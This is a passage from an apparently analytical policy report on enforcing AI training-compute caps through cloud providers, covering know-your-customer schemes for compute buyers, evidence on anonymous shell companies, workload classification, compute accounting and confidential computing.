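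Reports of what the chips are doing would be far harder to check. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, all of Colossus 2 could complete 10^26 FLOP in under three days and 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips spent that time training a model or answering users' questions. SpaceX publishes its figures for investors, who care about capacity and revenue and don't need a list of training runs. A private company might not even have to publish its capacity.

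The law could still require the list. The EU's notification duty applies to the developer of a large model, whether it rents or owns its chips. Heim and colleagues' proposal to treat an internal AI division as a customer would give a regulator records in the same form for rented and owned capacity. But a cloud provider's report is useful partly because the provider and the developer are different companies, so a regulator can compare their accounts. When the owner trains its own model, both accounts come from the same management. A regulator would need another source of information, such as an on-site inspector, an auditor with access to the logs, or employees who could report violations safely.

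The same problem applies to refusing service. A cloud provider can lock out a customer, but when a developer owns its cluster, no separate provider can do this, and the government has to act against the developer directly if it doesn't obey the law. Enforcement on self-owned clusters is therefore ordinary regulation of AI developers, and cloud providers add nothing to it.

SpaceX's case is less clear-cut because it has rented chips at both Colossus sites to Anthropic since May 2026, about 325,000 of them under the first agreements, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Anthropic now has all of Colossus 1. SpaceX would have to identify and measure Anthropic's use as any other provider would, but for the remaining chips at Colossus 2 it would report only on itself. The contracts help a regulator a little, because SpaceX can't train its own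 models on chips it has promised to Anthropic.

### From renting to leasing

In 2026, AI developers made more use of other companies' chips. OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the industry, and SpaceX began renting out compute as well as developing models. *SpaceX-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, summarises a New York Times report that Elon Musk told employees that renting compute to competitors earned more than using it for SpaceX's own products. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that computing leases also helped SpaceX's AI revenue overtake that of its satellite internet service. The shift could reverse quickly, because from early 2027 either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their agreements with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could then use the chips to train its own models again.

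The two biggest renters want more control over their data centers. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Under Anthropic's programme, Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its spending on compute, partly because its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors (Forlini).

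Anthropic's leases of Google-designed chips through the chip company Broadcom come to about $161 billion, roughly a fifth of the total value of the deals Tom's Hardware counted in the prospectus. That total mixes firm minimums with maximums and estimates, so the fraction is only a rough guide.

Leasing chips through a financing company would weaken enforcement by providers even if Anthropic never bought a chip. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, most of which Broadcom guarantees. The owner of the chips may have no engineers and no access to the machines. The landlord may control only the building and the electricity. The company that manages the data center might be able to disconnect the customer, but it may not own the chips or have signed the contract. A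 rule that places duties on "the provider" would have to define which of these companies that is, and the obvious choice is whoever can measure and switch off the chips. If that is Anthropic itself, the cluster should be treated as self-owned for purposes of enforcement.

### Whether many neoclouds make supervision harder

Musk has said there are more than 200 neoclouds and predicted that many will fail, because lenders have become reluctant to finance companies whose only large income is from AI data centers (Infobae). He competes with them, so he is not a neutral source, but the financial strain is real. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion that year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

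The number of neoclouds matters less when the cap is high, because a regulator worried about runs of 10^26 FLOP can begin with companies that have tens of thousands of fast chips in one place. It can find most of those companies from public contracts, chip sales and satellite images. It also helps that the most capable developers are moving into a small number of very large, conspicuous buildings. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

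With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nearly every neocloud would need supervision. Many of these companies are new and would have to build their customer checks from scratch. If many fail, as Musk expects, their chips will pass to creditors and buyers. A regulator could then lose track of the chips unless it registers them separately from the companies.

Reselling complicates supervision at any threshold. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and offers them to its own customers, the neocloud operates the machines, but its customer is Microsoft, which knows who the users are. A rule that requires only one of the two companies to report would have to give that company access to the other's records.

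## The 2023 proposal to identify large compute customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud providers to find out who is behind large training runs, since the name on an invoice may not reveal this. They took the idea from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) means establishing who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before and during service. When they wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced chips.

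### How the scheme would work

The scheme covers customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim suggest setting the first threshold at the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. They expect it to affect only a few customers, all able to afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as training became more efficient or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

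Providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), and they can convert chip-hours into FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Belfield's figure for GPT-4, it would equal roughly 14 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim propose warning the provider when a customer reaches levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer with 5,000 H100s would reach those levels after about 58 and 94 days, and the threshold itself after about 117 days. The provider would then have to end the customer's access unless the identity checks were complete.

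Egan and Heim expect providers to know about most large customers well before any warning. Clusters of thousands of connected chips are scarce, so a developer has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. They also think most customers will use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

Chip-hours give only an upper limit on the compute used for training. The proposal estimates that a developer's total compute use could be two to four times what goes into training, because the developer also runs experiments. This overcount matters little for an identity check but would matter a great deal for a ban. A running total with no time limit would also eventually catch steady, modest users. For example, 500 H100s in constant use would reach 14 million chip-hours in a little over three years. A workable rule would have to count chip-hours by project or over a fixed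 period.

For each company above the threshold, the provider would collect:

- its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, with a list of its directors, senior managers and board members;
- the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identification number of key staff and every beneficial owner;
- a general description of what the compute is for and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer rents it on.

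Egan and Heim borrow the Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Providers would check customers' answers against government registries. They would also monitor billing and cluster records, without reading code or data, for orders too large for the stated project or signs of training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify this way.

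A provider would report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible criteria include being on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. The criteria could also include strong ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. A well-known American developer could cross the threshold without meeting any of these criteria, in which case the provider would have a file on it but might not report it to the government.

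The government would gain the power to order a provider to pause or end service to any customer that violated the scheme, and to fine providers that deliberately failed to comply. Egan and Heim also recommend that companies on the Entity List need a licence for compute above the threshold. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, and could investigate customers and make spot checks. The scheme would not limit the size of training runs, so the government would need a separate rule to cap them, which providers could enforce through the same checks. President Trump had already ordered the department in 2021 to make IaaS providers verify their customers' identities, to defend against cyberattacks. Egan and Heim suggest combining light checks on all customers under that order with fuller checks on the largest. The department proposed a rule to carry out the order in January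 2024, which a later section covers.

### Why not just control chip sales

Egan and Heim mainly argue that access to a chip is easier to take back than the chip itself. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, the United States can't recall it or control what the buyer does with it. A few chips may be harmless, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into a powerful cluster. A cloud customer only rents the chips. The provider can see how much computing the customer uses and can cut off access, so the government could allow small jobs and stop large ones, and change the limit as risks changed.

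They also had commercial reasons. Customers who rent from American companies remain dependent on American chips and software, while a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers would lose those companies business and push China to develop its own capacity. The proposal did not include dropping controls on chip sales. It even suggested that threatening to withhold chips could ultimately make other countries adopt the scheme.

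The case for flexibility is good, but it depends on the provider acting in time. A provider can end a training run on day 90, but it can't take back a copy of the model that the customer has already downloaded. A sales control that works prevents the run from starting. The scheme also depends on the provider being subject to the laws of the United States or a cooperating country. Egan and Heim admit that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to countries with looser rules.

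### How banks check their customers

American banks must identify each customer and verify the identities of the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. They assess how risky each customer is, look more closely at the risky ones and monitor transactions. When a transaction looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the rules. The bank doesn't have to prove that a crime took place. It must also report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. The compute scheme similarly uses a fixed threshold for identity checks and a judgement about risk for reports.

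According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from banks rose sharply. More customers also split their cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring, which is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same thing by dividing large projects into smaller ones.

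To catch this, providers would have to share records. American antitrust law might restrict such exchanges between competitors, so the authors ask for official guidance. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would expose a developer that used the same name at both companies, but not one that used two unrelated names if both providers had accepted them.

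Compute providers would have far fewer customers to examine closely than a large bank does, and they already measure usage for billing. But banks' customer checks rely on institutions built over decades, including a network of 166 national intelligence units that share information on financial crime, and the compute scheme would start without any such institutions. Bank-style checking is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

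### What TD Bank's penalties show about enforcement

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and to failures in its controls. It agreed to pay American authorities about $3.09 billion in total, according to CP24's *TD fined US$3.09B as bank pleads guilty to U.S. charges* (2024).

Parts of TD Bank's compliance programme "appeared adequate on paper", the Justice Department said in an announcement reproduced in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). But between January 2018 and April 2024, its automatic monitoring left out 92% of transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Executives had kept the programme's budget flat while profits and risks grew. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.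 One of them gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so that they would keep processing its deposits.

Checking identity documents gives little protection when the person checking them has been bribed by the customer. FinCEN found that an employee of the bank had taken bribes to open accounts that were used to launder drug money, including some for shell companies. It also found that the bank had deliberately failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

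A cloud company is unlikely to leave 92% of its customers' chip-hours unmeasured, because it would lose revenue. It could more easily neglect checks that bring in no money, such as tracing who owns a customer or questioning a stated purpose. An auditor would therefore need to test real customer files, since a written policy is weak evidence that the company does these checks.

Slow enforcement is a more serious problem for a training limit. The failures at TD Bank ran from 2014 to 2023, even though regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns. The bank had also paid earlier fines, including $37.5 million to FinCEN for failing to report suspicious transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme in Florida. A late penalty may at least reduce future laundering, but a training run may last 100 days, and a fine ten years later would do nothing about the resulting model. Large penalties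 may still persuade providers to check customers properly, but only if providers expect the regulator to notice failures quickly.

### How easily people can buy anonymous companies

A shell company has no real business, but it can sign contracts, hold bank accounts and own property. Most have lawful uses, for instance as holding companies. They become a problem for customer checks when nobody can trace them to the people who control them. International standards therefore require governments to make sure authorities can find a company's real owners. In practice, this depends largely on whether the firms that set up companies ask their clients for identification.

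Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether those firms did so. Their team posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 e-mails (a later paper of theirs gives 7,146 approaches) to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, requesting a company and asking which documents they would have to supply. They assigned versions of the e-mail at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality. They counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document.

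The firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and asked for none at all in 22%. In a separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied required no identity documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues likewise report lower compliance in rich countries in *Anonymous shell companies*, using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries.

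The firms paid little attention to risk. In the international sample, they made an offer that required no documents in response to 8.7% of baseline e-mails, 8.9% of those suggesting corruption and 5.4% of those suggesting terrorist financing. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering extra money reduced requests for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2% of e-mails, but it also reduced offers requiring no documents, from 8.7% to 6.0%.

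*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares these results with a second round of about 5,400 approaches made in 2020 and 2021. Governments had tightened their rules on company ownership over the preceding decade.

| Outcome, as a share of approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
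| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

A buyer would have needed about 11 approaches to find an untraceable company in the first round and about 10 in the second. The researchers used different pools of firms in the two rounds, so they treat the apparent decline as tentative, but they find it hard to argue that the rules became more effective. One possible reason is that the new public ownership registries did not verify the information companies submitted. For example, the British registry listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was "Heaven".

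The experiment tested firms that sell companies, and the researchers judged the firms' e-mail replies without completing any purchases. A cloud provider negotiating a contract worth tens of millions of dollars would presumably take more care. But in a related study, the same researchers approached banks about accounts for shell companies and reported that the banks were also remarkably insensitive to risk. Banks have had a legal duty to know their customers for much longer than cloud providers would have.

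### What US law now requires companies to disclose

Egan and Heim hoped that the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, would make it easier to identify who was behind shell companies. The act required tens of millions of companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Reporting began in January 2024, but court orders soon interrupted it. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies, and FinCEN (2025) issued an interim rule that removed it for all companies created in the United States.

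Under a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States may still have to report their owners, and they report only non-US owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information that US persons had already provided. Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026) points out that an American company is exempt even if foreigners ultimately own or control it. Officials enforcing export controls would want to know about such foreign control.

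A separate rule still requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts, though FinCEN loosened it in February 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may now limit these checks to when a customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for another check. A cloud provider could ask customers for the documents they gave their banks, but in most cases there is no longer a federal ownership report for investigators to compare them with.

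The law may change again. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the Act, leaving in place a ruling that upheld it. Later that month twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the final rule, which they say exempts 99.9% of companies, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). The Act remains in force, so a future administration could also restore the reporting duty without new legislation.

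### Whether a frontier customer could hide

The best argument for the scheme is that very few customers need this much compute. The 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier would take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million at an assumed price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. An unknown company that placed such an order would attract attention even without a KYC law, because the provider would want to know whether it could pay. The company would also need engineers capable of using 29,000 chips, and the industry is small enough that people would probably wonder who they were. Officials could investigate each of these customers individually, whereas bank regulators could not because banks have too many customers.

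However, a document check mainly tests whether a customer's papers are genuine and consistent. A front company with real money, real directors and a valid registration may pass. Its ability to pay will also reassure the sales team, which has little reason to look further. Front companies are harder to detect when a state is behind the purchase, because the state can provide both the money and a credible business. Megaspeed, a Singapore company discussed in a later section, has faced questions about who is behind its purchases of American chips.

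The scheme is most likely to catch such a front after the contract is signed. Egan and Heim's high-risk criteria include connections from a country of concern and large flows of data to or from it. A provider can observe both without reading the data, and they are harder to explain away than a missing form. Neither proves that a customer is a front, since many legitimate companies have foreign staff and customers, so somebody would still have to investigate.

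A lower threshold would weaken the argument from size. At the same assumed prices, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would cost about $1.4 million to $2.1 million. Many ordinary companies spend that much on cloud services, so a front company would not stand out, and officials could not investigate every customer of that size. Identity checks are therefore much more useful for enforcing a cap near the frontier than one well below it.

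Cloud providers have little difficulty identifying the best-known developers, whatever the threshold. Amazon and Google know that Anthropic is a customer without checking identity documents. To enforce a training cap against such a developer, a provider would need to know how the developer was using the chips.

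## The 2024 proposal to classify and measure customers' workloads

A cloud provider can check who is renting 29,000 accelerators, but enforcing a training cap also requires knowing what the customer does with them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can infer roughly what kind of job the chips are running (workload classification) and estimate how much compute it uses (compute accounting) without reading the customer's code or data. Both methods draw largely on records that providers already keep, but the evidence for compute accounting is much stronger.

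### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft. This matters for a training cap because someone who steals a finished model's weights can skip most of the training. Heim and colleagues think a good provider's ordinary security, combined with good practice by the customer, will stop most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly too weak against hackers working for a state.

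As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used which machines and when, and as a verifier, it checks whether that information fits what the customer has said. A developer might claim to be training several small models rather than one large one, and the provider would compare that claim with the chips' activity. Keeping records requires no such analysis, so a government could demand records well before anyone had settled how to check them.

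As an enforcer, the provider restricts service. It could close the customer's account, stop a single job, reduce the number of chips, or withhold a large cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Banks similarly hold payments while they investigate them. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because a provider may have to act on information from law enforcement that would not appear in its own records.

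Providers would also have a duty to report to the government, but in many cases Heim and colleagues would let a provider keep its records and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. They accept that regulators may want automatic reports of large training runs. A cap would probably need them, because a regulator can't ask for the records of a run it doesn't know about.

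### What a provider already sees

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarises what they found.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
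| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Depends on how the provider checks |

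Billing records are the hardest to falsify, but they don't show what the chips did. Providers may lack more detailed measurements for some of the customers who matter most, because a customer can rent "bare metal" servers, on which it controls all the software. The provider still controls the network and can measure power, but it will struggle to tell how busy the chips are or what kind of arithmetic they perform. A regulator that wanted this information would probably have to make such customers install monitoring software or accept an auditor.

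### Telling training from other jobs

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so they stay about equally busy throughout. They send little data to the internet. During inference, when a model answers users' questions, the chips are busier at some hours than at others, and data flows in and out constantly.

Other signals help separate AI from the scientific and graphics jobs that also run on accelerators. AI software often uses low-precision arithmetic, which most scientific software avoids, and some chips have built-in counters that record which kind a job uses. The most telling signal would be repeated rewriting of the model's weights in memory, which training requires and ordinary inference doesn't. According to Heim and colleagues, providers can't currently observe this.

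Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would start by listing the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model. It would run or simulate known jobs on each, record the signals they produce, and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into types. Customers who rent one of these set-ups would have to declare what they were doing. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's output and ask the customer questions when the two disagreed or the classifier was unsure.

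The best-known accuracy figure for such classifiers, 95%, comes from data that MIT collected on a research cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) described the data and published the first results in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran 3,430 jobs on a system with 448 Nvidia V100 chips, which are two generations older than the H100, and labelled each job by the type of neural network it used. They divided the ten main types, including image-recognition and language models, into 26 classes. Seven sensors recorded each chip's activity, memory use, temperature and power. A classifier had to identify a job's class from about a minute of readings.

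Their best classifier was right 93.02% of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of each job, but only 81.80% of the time when given the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the network. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) later reported more than 95% accuracy on the same dataset after testing simpler ways to summarise readings of different lengths.

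Every labelled job in the MIT data was a training job, and the classifiers only had to identify which network each job was training, so these results don't show that a provider can tell training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the 95% figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, which the experiment didn't measure. Training and inference on a large cluster may well be easier to tell apart than 26 kinds of network, because their patterns differ more, but that is a guess until someone tests it on frontier-scale jobs.

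Heim and colleagues caution that in most of this research, the experimenters ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The experiments also covered few types and sizes of cluster. They add that an error rate of 5% may be too high if each error could lead to a report to the government. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and ten of them are really training runs. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. A provider could use such a classifier to decide which customers to question, but it would need more evidence before cutting anyone off.

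Customers could make a training run harder to identify by sending fake traffic to the outside, using unusual number formats, or leaving some of the chips' capacity idle. These disguises all waste compute, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste might make many of them too expensive. That seems optimistic for a determined developer. If a disguise slowed the chips by 20%, the customer would need 25% more chip-hours. For the run of 10^26 FLOP that would cost $140 million to $210 million to rent, this would add about $35 million to $53 million, which a developer that expected to earn billions from the model could afford. As of April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

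Even an honest customer's pattern will change as developers adopt new chips and training methods, so providers would have to keep retraining their classifiers.

### Estimating how much compute a customer used

For compute accounting, a provider can combine billing records with an assumed utilisation to get what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical estimate. For an empirical estimate, the provider measures what the chips did, using operation counters, memory traffic, data exchanged between chips, or power. Power is the roughest of these measures because it doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic.

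Heim and colleagues don't give a numerical margin of error, but a hypothetical example shows where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s for 120 days, and the law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed the whole time, they would perform about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how the estimate changes as the provider learns more, assuming the provider's measurements are accurate to within 5%.

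| What the provider knows | Best estimate (FLOP) | Plausible range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Bills only; assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 30–50% utilisation | 8.2 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Bills only; customer may have used 8-bit arithmetic | No good single figure | 6.2 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Measured: 16-bit arithmetic at 42% utilisation | 8.6 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 to 9.0 × 10^25 |
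| Also measured: one job used 75% of the compute | 6.5 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 to 6.8 × 10^25 |

The provider can't tell from its bills whether this customer stayed under the limit. Once it measures the precision and utilisation, it can clear the customer, because even the total for all jobs is below 10^26. It needs to know how the compute was divided among jobs only when the total exceeds the limit. Traffic between chips can help show this division, since chips that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job.

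Common monitoring tools report how much of the time a chip is busy. A provider that estimated compute from this figure alone could greatly overestimate it, because a chip can be busy nearly all the time and perform only 40% of the operations it could. Even a precise count of operations gives only an upper limit on the compute used for training.

Workload accounting is more useful than classification for enforcing a cap on training compute. Existing equipment can reduce its error, and a customer can't easily train a model without performing the operations being counted. But each provider can only count operations on its own chips, so a developer can still avoid the cap by dividing a run between providers.

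### What the provider can't see

Heim and colleagues found no way for a provider to check the details of a job without access to the customer's code or data. Without that access, the provider can't tell what data the customer trained on, how they designed the model, or whether they ran a required safety test. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but a provider that followed every step described so far still couldn't tell whether a customer's data was protein data or text from novels.

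Training that starts from downloaded weights can also produce chip readings similar to those from training from scratch, so the provider couldn't tell when to apply Scher and colleagues' lower limit for further training.

Confidential computing might fill part of this gap. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts inside the sealed area, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. An outsider can then check the signature.

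For a safety test, the developer and the regulator could agree on a test program and record its fingerprint. The developer would load its model and the program into the sealed area. The chip would then release only the score and signed fingerprints of the program and the model. The regulator would know which model had received the score, without seeing the weights. It would still have to make sure that the developer later released the same model.

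Showing that a developer did not use a forbidden dataset is harder. A signed record of one training run doesn't show what the developer did on other machines, so the regulator would also need a nearly complete account of the developer's compute. The regulator would have to recognise the forbidden data too, which is difficult because even a slight change to a file gives it a new fingerprint.

Manufacturers already sell chips with these features, including the H100, but researchers haven't fully tested them for this purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing an earlier source, says confidential computing on AI chips did not yet work for jobs that use several chips, though Nvidia planned to add this. Newer chips may not have that limit, but protecting tens of thousands of chips for months is still a much bigger task than running one test on one server. Researchers have also repeatedly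 broken into sealed areas on ordinary processors, for example by measuring differences in timing or power. Until the technology matures, a regulator that needs to know about data or safety tests will have to ask the developer or send an inspector.

### The 2026 audit of compute supplied to customers

Before BIS adopted its rule on remote access, Avellar and Grunewald turned compute accounting into a procedure that they think the US government could introduce in about a year. Their "compute provisioning audit" would check whether foreign cloud companies met a possible condition on chip exports, under which they could buy American chips only if they each supplied no more than a set amount of compute to customers outside the United States.

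The cloud company would link its cluster allocation logs, its billing or usage records, and any measurements of utilisation or power to each customer. It would calculate the FLOP for every job, add up each customer's jobs, and check that the result was consistent with the total hours billed. Twice a year it would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or a BIS-accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the government could apply the audit only to customers above a certain number of chip-hours per quarter in high-risk countries.

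A provider that didn't measure utilisation could use a default figure or estimate it from power consumption. A default is simple, but it favours skilled customers. If BIS set the default at 40% and a customer achieved 50%, the report would understate that customer's compute by a fifth.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning that it gives real assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. The rating is their judgement and doesn't come from a trial. They concede that companies could falsify the records. Comparing jobs with billed hours would catch careless omissions, but a dishonest provider could alter both sets of records. An auditor could make that harder by also checking how many chips the provider had bought and how much electricity it used, since missing jobs would make many chips appear idle. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.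 Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need an unusually large amount of compute.

Two reports a year are enough for a limit on how much compute a provider supplies, because the government can punish the provider or refuse it more chips afterwards. They would be too slow for a training cap, because a 100-day run could start just after one report and finish about 80 days before the next. To stop such a run, the provider would have to calculate the same totals every day and alert the regulator before the customer reached the limit, as Egan and Heim propose for identity checks.

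### Customers' confidentiality

Companies that rent accelerators from cloud providers have good reasons to object to this monitoring. The MIT experiments show that a minute of sensor readings can reveal what kind of network a customer is training. A developer may consider that a trade secret, and its provider may also be a competitor, as several of Anthropic's providers are.

Customers may also fear that governments will gain access to their data. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and that the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts in 2022. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. A foreign developer might reasonably conclude that the US government could obtain anything an American provider recorded.

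Heim and colleagues reply that the monitoring would affect only a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals more than companies. Providers could keep the detailed records themselves and inform the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the provider could report to the customer's own government.

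These replies are convincing for compute totals, since a figure of 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP reveals little about how a model works and competitors can often estimate it. The replies are less convincing for detailed readings from individual chips, which reveal more as classifiers improve. A sensible rule would rely on totals for most customers. If a customer's total came close to the limit, an independent auditor would examine the detailed readings instead of the provider's own AI staff.

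Monitoring the content of customers' jobs would be much more intrusive. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss using it to detect dangerous uses of finished models, but question whether it would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs one of the largest clouds. Enforcing a training cap doesn't require that much access, but enforcing rules about training data or model misuse might. Confidential computing could let customers prove facts about their jobs, but it would also hide everything else from a provider that had a legal duty to inspect it.

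### Capability gained after pre-training

A FLOP threshold relies on training compute being a fair guide to what a model can do. That guide was most reliable when most of the compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large general dataset. Since late 2024, according to Goemans and colleagues, developers have devoted far more resources to post-training, which refines the model afterwards. People can also make a finished model more capable without changing it, by giving it more compute for each answer or building it into a larger system with software tools.

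According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways around a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a small model after training it below the threshold, and using the compute for inference instead.

A provider can count the post-training and inference that a customer runs on its chips if a rule requires it, because the customer's compute total already includes them. Regulators who count only pre-training would be choosing to leave them out. But including post-training makes classification harder. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces many attempts at a task, and the software adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so the chips will probably show a mixture of training and inference patterns.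 A developer could claim that a long reinforcement learning run was serving users, and the provider might find this hard to disprove.

Limits on training are even less able to control gains made at inference, when a trained model is run. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that let a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by producing and combining many answers. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests while generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much reasoning text. Better software around a model can matter as much and may need little compute. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.

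The main reply is that the underlying model still limits what these methods can achieve. Big Sleep and other prominent examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this and say that controls on models should remain alongside new controls. They also expect complex systems of tools and agents to gain more from better models. This is one reason to favor a training cap, because preventing the next generation of models would also limit what people could build on them. The cap would not prevent improvements to existing models, so it would slow progress in AI capabilities but not stop it.

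Providers could also watch for unusual amounts of inference. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a sudden increase, combined with an automated warning about dangerous content, might justify a closer look at a customer's logs. They are unsure whether misuse would require enough compute to stand out, and many legitimate customers also run models for long periods. A provider enforcing a training cap has an easier task because it is looking for a few enormous jobs.

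## The federal customer identification rule proposed in January 2024

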